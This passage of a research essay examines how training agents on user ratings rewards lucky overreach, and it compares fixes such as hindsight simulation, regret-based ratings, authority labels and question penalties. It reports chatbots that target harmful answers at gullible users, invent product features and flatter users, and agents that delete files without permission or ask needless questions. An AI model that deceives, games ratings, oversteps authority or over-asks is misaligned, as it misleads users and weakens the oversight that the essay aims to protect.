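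When only 2% of users rewarded harmful answers, the chatbot also learned to identify those users from notes about their personalities and give harmful answers selectively to them. An agent might similarly learn to overstep mainly with users who seldom check its work, if something in the session identifies them. This would be hard to detect from the agent's average behaviour.

When another language model filtered harmful booking conversations out of the training data, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of making them. Adding ordinary safety data had little effect on the harmful behaviour in therapy-style conversations, even when that data made up three-quarters of the total.

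### The GPT-4o update

User ratings probably changed how OpenAI's GPT-4o model behaved in a ChatGPT update that the company withdrew in April 2025. The updated model flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI says the GPT‑4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory, more recent data and a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping the model from becoming too agreeable. It says that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses", and that the ratings probably amplified the change. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company also blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

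This supports the third claim of the hypothesis, that users' judgments can influence the reward and change a model's behaviour when other signals don't counteract them. However, OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish a test of the ratings alone. The memory feature also seems to have made the model more agreeable in some cases.

The update is weaker evidence of which way feedback would push an agent, because a model that urges a user to act impulsively has not itself acted without permission. An agent trained to please might interpret a vague request broadly and do more than the user wanted, or it might follow instructions closely and ask whenever it was unsure.

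OpenAI had also tested the model before the release on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response. A trial that relies on users' approval could also miss an agent's overreach if the users had not yet discovered what the agent had done.

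## Collecting feedback that separates the decision from its result

Companies that train agents on people's judgments can change what raters see, what questions they answer, and how their answers become rewards. These changes fix different problems, and some of them conflict.

### Hiding the result or simulating it

The simplest way to keep luck out of a rating is to collect it before anybody knows the result, as the Tilburg experiment did with half of its principals. But raters then don't see real harm and have to guess the risk. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* recommends telling raters about an agent's known limitations, or showing them examples of its current behaviour, before they judge. For deletions, a company could tell raters the measured failure rate, but only if it has tracked late failures, and raters would still have to understand what the rate means.

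Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS* ("reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation"), took the opposite approach and showed raters simulated consequences. They trained small chatbots to advise shoppers. The chatbot could see every product's features, but the shopper could not. A language model played a shopper with a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and decided what to buy. In ordinary training it judged the chatbot's service immediately after deciding, while in the new method it was first told whether the product met the requirement.

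The researchers scored each purchase from −1, for a product that failed the requirement, to 1, for the cheapest one that met it, with 0 for buying nothing. After training on immediate feedback, purchases with one chatbot averaged −0.71, although satisfaction was 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1. Chatbots trained this way claimed features that products lacked. After training on feedback given with simulated hindsight, purchases averaged 0.18 and satisfaction 0.41.

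The researchers then had 200 people use another chatbot, trained in one of the two ways.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the result (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the result (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score of the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally satisfied with the two versions until they learned what they had bought. The simulated result depends on the purchase, so the chatbot gains nothing by raising false hopes. The same method could stop an agent from winning approval with a misleading closing message. The simulation doesn't have to be very accurate. When the small chatbot's own model simulated the results, the average score fell only from 0.18 to 0.12.

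But the shopping chatbot usually knew whether a product met the requirement, so a bad purchase was good evidence of bad advice. An agent deleting a configuration file, however, may not know whether a billing job reads it. Showing the rater one simulated result would reveal some of the harm that an early rating misses, but the rating would again depend partly on luck.

Raters could instead see several simulated results together. Suppose a rater sees 20 possible continuations of the deletion, 18 harmless and two with broken billing. If a harmless result is worth 1 and broken billing −20, the average is −1.1, so asking first, at −0.2, is better. The rater must see the results together because if 20 raters each saw one, 18 might prefer the deletion, and a preference model would learn from that majority.

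This would be harder for rare failures. If a deletion goes wrong one time in 1,000, 20 simulations have a 98% chance of showing no failure. A company could deliberately include a failure and tell raters how likely it is, but the rating would then depend on that estimate. With the values above, deleting is better than asking only if the chance of failure is below 5.7%. A simulation that showed a 5% risk when the real risk was 10% would still encourage overreach.

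The simulation must also continue until the billing job runs. Liang and colleagues prove that as the simulated period gets longer, ratings approach those of someone who has seen every consequence. The proof assumes a standard model of how people choose. They accept that simple simulations may miss complicated chains of cause and effect. Nobody appears to have tested whether seeing several simulated results removes outcome bias from ratings of agents.

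### Judging a step by what was known

Raters could also compare a decision with the best alternative available at the time. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, call the difference in value *regret*. Let *V\**(*s*) be the average value of acting as well as possible from situation *s*, and *Q\**(*s*, *a*) the average value of taking step *a* first and then acting as well as possible. The regret of a run is the sum over its steps:

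regret = Σ [*V\**(*s*) − *Q\**(*s*, *a*)].

Regret then replaces the scores in the Bradley-Terry formula, with less regret being better:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(regret(B) − regret(A)).

If the deletion has a 90% chance of success, deleting is worth −1.1 on average and asking is worth −0.2. Asking is the better choice, so it has a regret of 0, while deleting has a regret of 0.9 whether or not the billing breaks. A rater who judges by regret prefers asking 71% of the time. A rater who judges only by results prefers a lucky deletion to asking 77% of the time. Knox and colleagues give the example of a lottery ticket, which can win even though buying it was a bad decision.

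The formula requires raters to recognise the best available step, which means knowing the risks, and to prefer it to a worse step that happened to succeed. Knox and colleagues found that regret predicted people's choices better than the total reward earned within each clip. But their volunteers judged clips from a simulated delivery game in which chance played no part, so the experiment couldn't show whether people would refuse to reward luck.

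Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to get people to judge paths by regret. Showing people each path's regret worked, but a company can't normally do this, because calculating regret requires the values that the ratings are supposed to reveal. Teaching people to calculate regret also worked within the same game. But when the researchers taught ten people in one game and tested them in another, the lessons had no significant effect on their choices, which the researchers suspect was due to fatigue.

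Changing the question takes much less work. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved choices slightly towards regret, but the difference was not significant, nor was it in a version with random events. In that version, a third wording, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", significantly increased agreement with regret, although the researchers had designed it for another purpose. These groups had only nine or ten people each, so better wording may still help.

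Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also suggest collecting judgments of both the result and the decision. People can prefer winning a lottery to losing it and still think that buying the ticket was a mistake. Similarly, a company needs to know how bad broken billing is and whether the deletion was a sensible risk.

A company could also compare the result with what the agent expected. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Hindsight*, asked a model to predict whether its action would succeed, then doubled the weight of training examples it predicted wrongly. On a test of tool use, 33.6% of the successes it predicted late in training were failures, compared with 40.7% under the original method. Average accuracy barely changed. But the method also doubles the weight of unexpected successes, so an agent that expected trouble, deleted a file anyway and got lucky would receive extra reinforcement.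 Better predictions would help an agent apply its threshold for acting, but they don't ensure that the threshold is right.

### Separate labels for authority and severity

Raters can judge a step's risk accurately without establishing whether the user authorised it. A company could therefore also ask them, separately, whether the request authorised the step and how much harm the step did.

Let *v* be the penalty for an unauthorised step. As before, a success earns *a*, a noticed failure costs *b*, a question costs *u*, and users notice a share *d* of failures before rating. Acting then earns more than asking when

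*p* > 1 − (*a* + *u* − *v*)/(*d*(*a* + *b*)).

In the running example, *a* = 1 and *u* = 0.2. The table shows how the labels change the threshold for deleting the configuration file.

| What the reward includes | Users notice every failure | Users notice half |
|---|---|---|
| One rating (*b* = 1) | 40% | none: acting always pays |
| Severity (*b* = 20) | 94% | 89% |
| Authority, with a penalty of 0.5 (*b* = 1) | 65% | 30% |
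| Severity, and authority with a penalty of 0.5 | 97% | 93% |
| Authority, with a penalty of 1.2 (with or without severity) | 100% | 100% |

Once the penalty for an unauthorised step reaches *a* + *u*, or 1.2 here, the agent never gets more reward for deleting the file than for asking. This holds even if users notice few failures, because a rater can compare the request with the log without waiting for the billing to fail. Severity labels alone would still let the agent delete the file without permission when the deletion is 99% safe. But they also apply to authorised work, where an agent can do serious damage without overreaching.

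Raters can also get authority labels wrong. If they label as unauthorised a step that the request plainly implied, such as editing the faulty function, the agent will learn to ask needless questions. So raters would need clear examples of implied permission.

Asking the same person separate questions may not be enough, since the result still affected how people in the American survey rated the decision. In a safer design, one group would see only the request and the agent's steps, and judge whether the user had authorised those steps. A second group would see the consequences and judge how severe they were. This would cost more, and it is unclear how much bias it would remove, though answers to "did the user authorise this?" may depend less on luck than answers to "was this a good decision?"

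Software can check some limits without raters. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) describes a reward of *u* − *λv*, where *u* is 1 for a finished task, *v* is the number of tool calls that a written policy would deny, and *λ* sets the size of the penalty. The software checks each call using the facts available at the time, so the result doesn't affect whether it counts as a violation. In practice, the researchers kept only runs that finished the task without a denied call.

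Among the runs selected by success alone, 71 contained a call the policy would deny. In 26 of these, the call was a change the user had requested. A policy can therefore forbid what a user wants, and it can also permit a step the user never authorised.

### Feedback on one step

It is hard to tell from a single score for a long run which step was wrong. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a way to correct one step. In a run with hundreds of tool calls, calling a tool that doesn't exist has almost no effect on the final reward if the model recovers. Cursor therefore inserts a short hint just before the mistake, such as a reminder of the available tools. The hint changes the probabilities the model gives to its next words and commands. Cursor then trains the model to give similar probabilities at that step without the hint, while keeping the ordinary reward for the whole run.

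For the configuration file, the hint might be: "The user asked you only to fix the test. Report other possible changes." This would make the deletion less likely without penalising the agent for fixing the test.

However, a person or program must first find the unauthorised step and write a suitable hint. The hint should contain only what the agent could have known at the time. A hint such as "The billing job needs this file" relies on hindsight and might teach the agent to guess facts it cannot check. Cursor used the method for tool errors, coding style and communication, but did not report whether it reduced overreach.

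*RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) also targets individual actions, using penalties that a program can check automatically. Its training method compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every attempt passes the tests, a reward for success alone gives them all the same score, even if some agents deleted the file and others left it alone. Adding a penalty for the deletion lowers the scores of the attempts that deleted it.

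In the study's simulated administration and customer-service tasks, agents trained only on success broke rules in nearly every run. Adding penalties, credits for following the rules and a few examples of good behaviour brought violations close to zero with little loss of success. On a harder test using real commands, penalties cut violations from 3.71 to 0.66 per run. The small model solved only about a tenth of these tasks with or without penalties, so this test doesn't show how much penalties would reduce a capable agent's success.

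When Li and Shi removed the reward for success and kept only the penalty, the agents stopped completing tasks, because they could avoid every penalty by doing nothing. Li and Shi therefore recommend penalising specific bad actions and keeping the reward for finishing the job.

### Setting a price for questions

Discouraging overreach could still produce an agent that constantly asks for permission, as Composer did when questions carried no penalty. A small penalty for each question can prevent this. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) deducts 0.03 per question, so an agent that asks three questions and then makes a decision worth 0.90 earns 0.81. Another question is worthwhile only if it is expected to raise the decision's value by more than 0.03.

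The right number of questions also depends on the penalty for failure. Suppose asking a question carries a penalty of 0.2 and the answer shows whether the file is safe to delete. If the penalty for failure is 1, the agent should ask when the chance of failure is above 20%, but if the penalty is 20, it should ask when the chance is above 1%. If the reward ignores severity, the agent will still ask too few questions even when the penalty for asking is reasonable.

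People's choices can help set an agent's penalty for messaging the user. *RideWay* (Han, Fang and colleagues, 2026) asked people which of two successful runs by a taxi-booking agent was more efficient, and estimated from their choices that an extra message to the user deserved about twice the penalty of an extra tool call. Because every run had succeeded, the comparisons measured the burden of a question but not the failures it might have prevented. They also can't show how that burden compares with the harm of losing a database.

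A fixed penalty for asking is the same for a quick, necessary question as for a confusing or pointless one. *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (2025) instead bases the penalty on the effort needed to answer. A run earns a bonus of 0.05 if all its questions are easy, loses 0.1 for each question of medium effort, and loses 0.5 for each difficult one. Asking more easy questions doesn't increase the bonus.

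In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) also consider whether a question was worth asking. Each optional question carries a penalty of one to three units, depending on how hard it is to read and how avoidable it is. A language model judges the question's value before seeing the reply or the final result, so an answer such as "nothing uses that file" can't count against a sensible question. Confirmations that the rules require carry no penalty, so a company could exempt permission requests for irreversible deletions by requiring them.

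In simulated customer service, limiting agents to between one and three optional questions cut the burden on users by 36% to 73%, while the agents kept 86% to 94% of the reward they earned with unlimited questions. But after reaching its limit, an agent had to continue without asking anything optional. For an agent that can delete files, such a limit is safe only if the list of required confirmations covers every dangerous step.

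*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) uses a score that falls if an agent asks too little or too much. The score is the harmonic mean of two shares: the share of the agent's questions that were relevant and the share of the missing facts that it obtained. An agent that needs four facts and gets them with four relevant questions among 50 has shares of 8% and 100%, so it scores 15%. An agent that obtains none of the facts scores zero. But the score counts every missing fact equally, whether it concerns a button's colour or the only copy of a database.

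### Simulated users and inherited silence

Testing these rewards on real users would be slow, and risky if an agent can destroy their work. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) built simulated users from 89 recorded coding sessions. For each session, language models inferred what the developer wanted, what made them accept or reject work, and what prompted each request. The simulated user could then respond to a new agent whose actions differed from those in the recording.

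To test this, the researchers replayed each session with one agent instructed to repeat actions the developer had objected to, and another instructed to avoid them. They scored each replay by the work completed and the number of messages the user had to send. The agent that avoided the unwanted actions did better in 52 sessions and worse in 23, with 14 ties. Counting each tie as half a win, it won 66.3% of the time. With three other kinds of simulated user, it won between 51% and 56%, which was not significantly better than chance.

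The simulated users reproduce some real pushback, but far from perfectly. In 52% of replays, they asked for extra work that the developer never requested, and in 21% they left out a request that still applied. When 16 people reviewed replays of their own sessions, they marked 49% of the simulated replies as sounding like them, 38% as partly like them and 13% as unlike them.

Simulated users also don't object to overreach when the recorded developer said nothing about it. Kim and colleagues assume that a developer accepted any result they did not object to, and list this as a limitation. If the original agent deleted a configuration file and the developer never noticed, the simulated user treats the deletion as acceptable. If only the new agent deletes the file, the recording may not show how the developer would react, in which case the simulated user ignores the deletion. The simulated user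 reads every command and result, unlike many real users, but objects only for reasons found in the recording.

The score could also discourage questions if a company used it as a reward. It multiplies the share of goals completed by (*real messages* + 1)/(*simulated messages* + 1). Suppose the original developer sent four messages after the opening request. If an agent completes every goal but asks a question, and the simulated user sends a fifth message to answer it, the agent scores 5/6, or 0.83. If the agent completes every goal but deletes the file without asking, and the simulated user sends only four messages, it scores 1.

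Making simulated users more like real ones wouldn't necessarily solve this problem. *TellOnce* (2026) compared simulated corrections with those of five AI researchers at 357 moments when they had corrected an agent and 433 when they had not. The simulated feedback identified the underlying preference in about two-thirds of the real corrections. The test also gives credit for staying silent whenever the researcher did, so a simulated user that pointed out overreach the researcher had missed would count as less accurate.

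Companies could collect the missing objections by asking developers about steps they never mentioned. The people who reviewed replays for Kim and colleagues could also have marked each unrequested action in their original sessions as authorised, unauthorised or unnoticed. A simulated user could then use their answers to object to overreach that had seemed to succeed.
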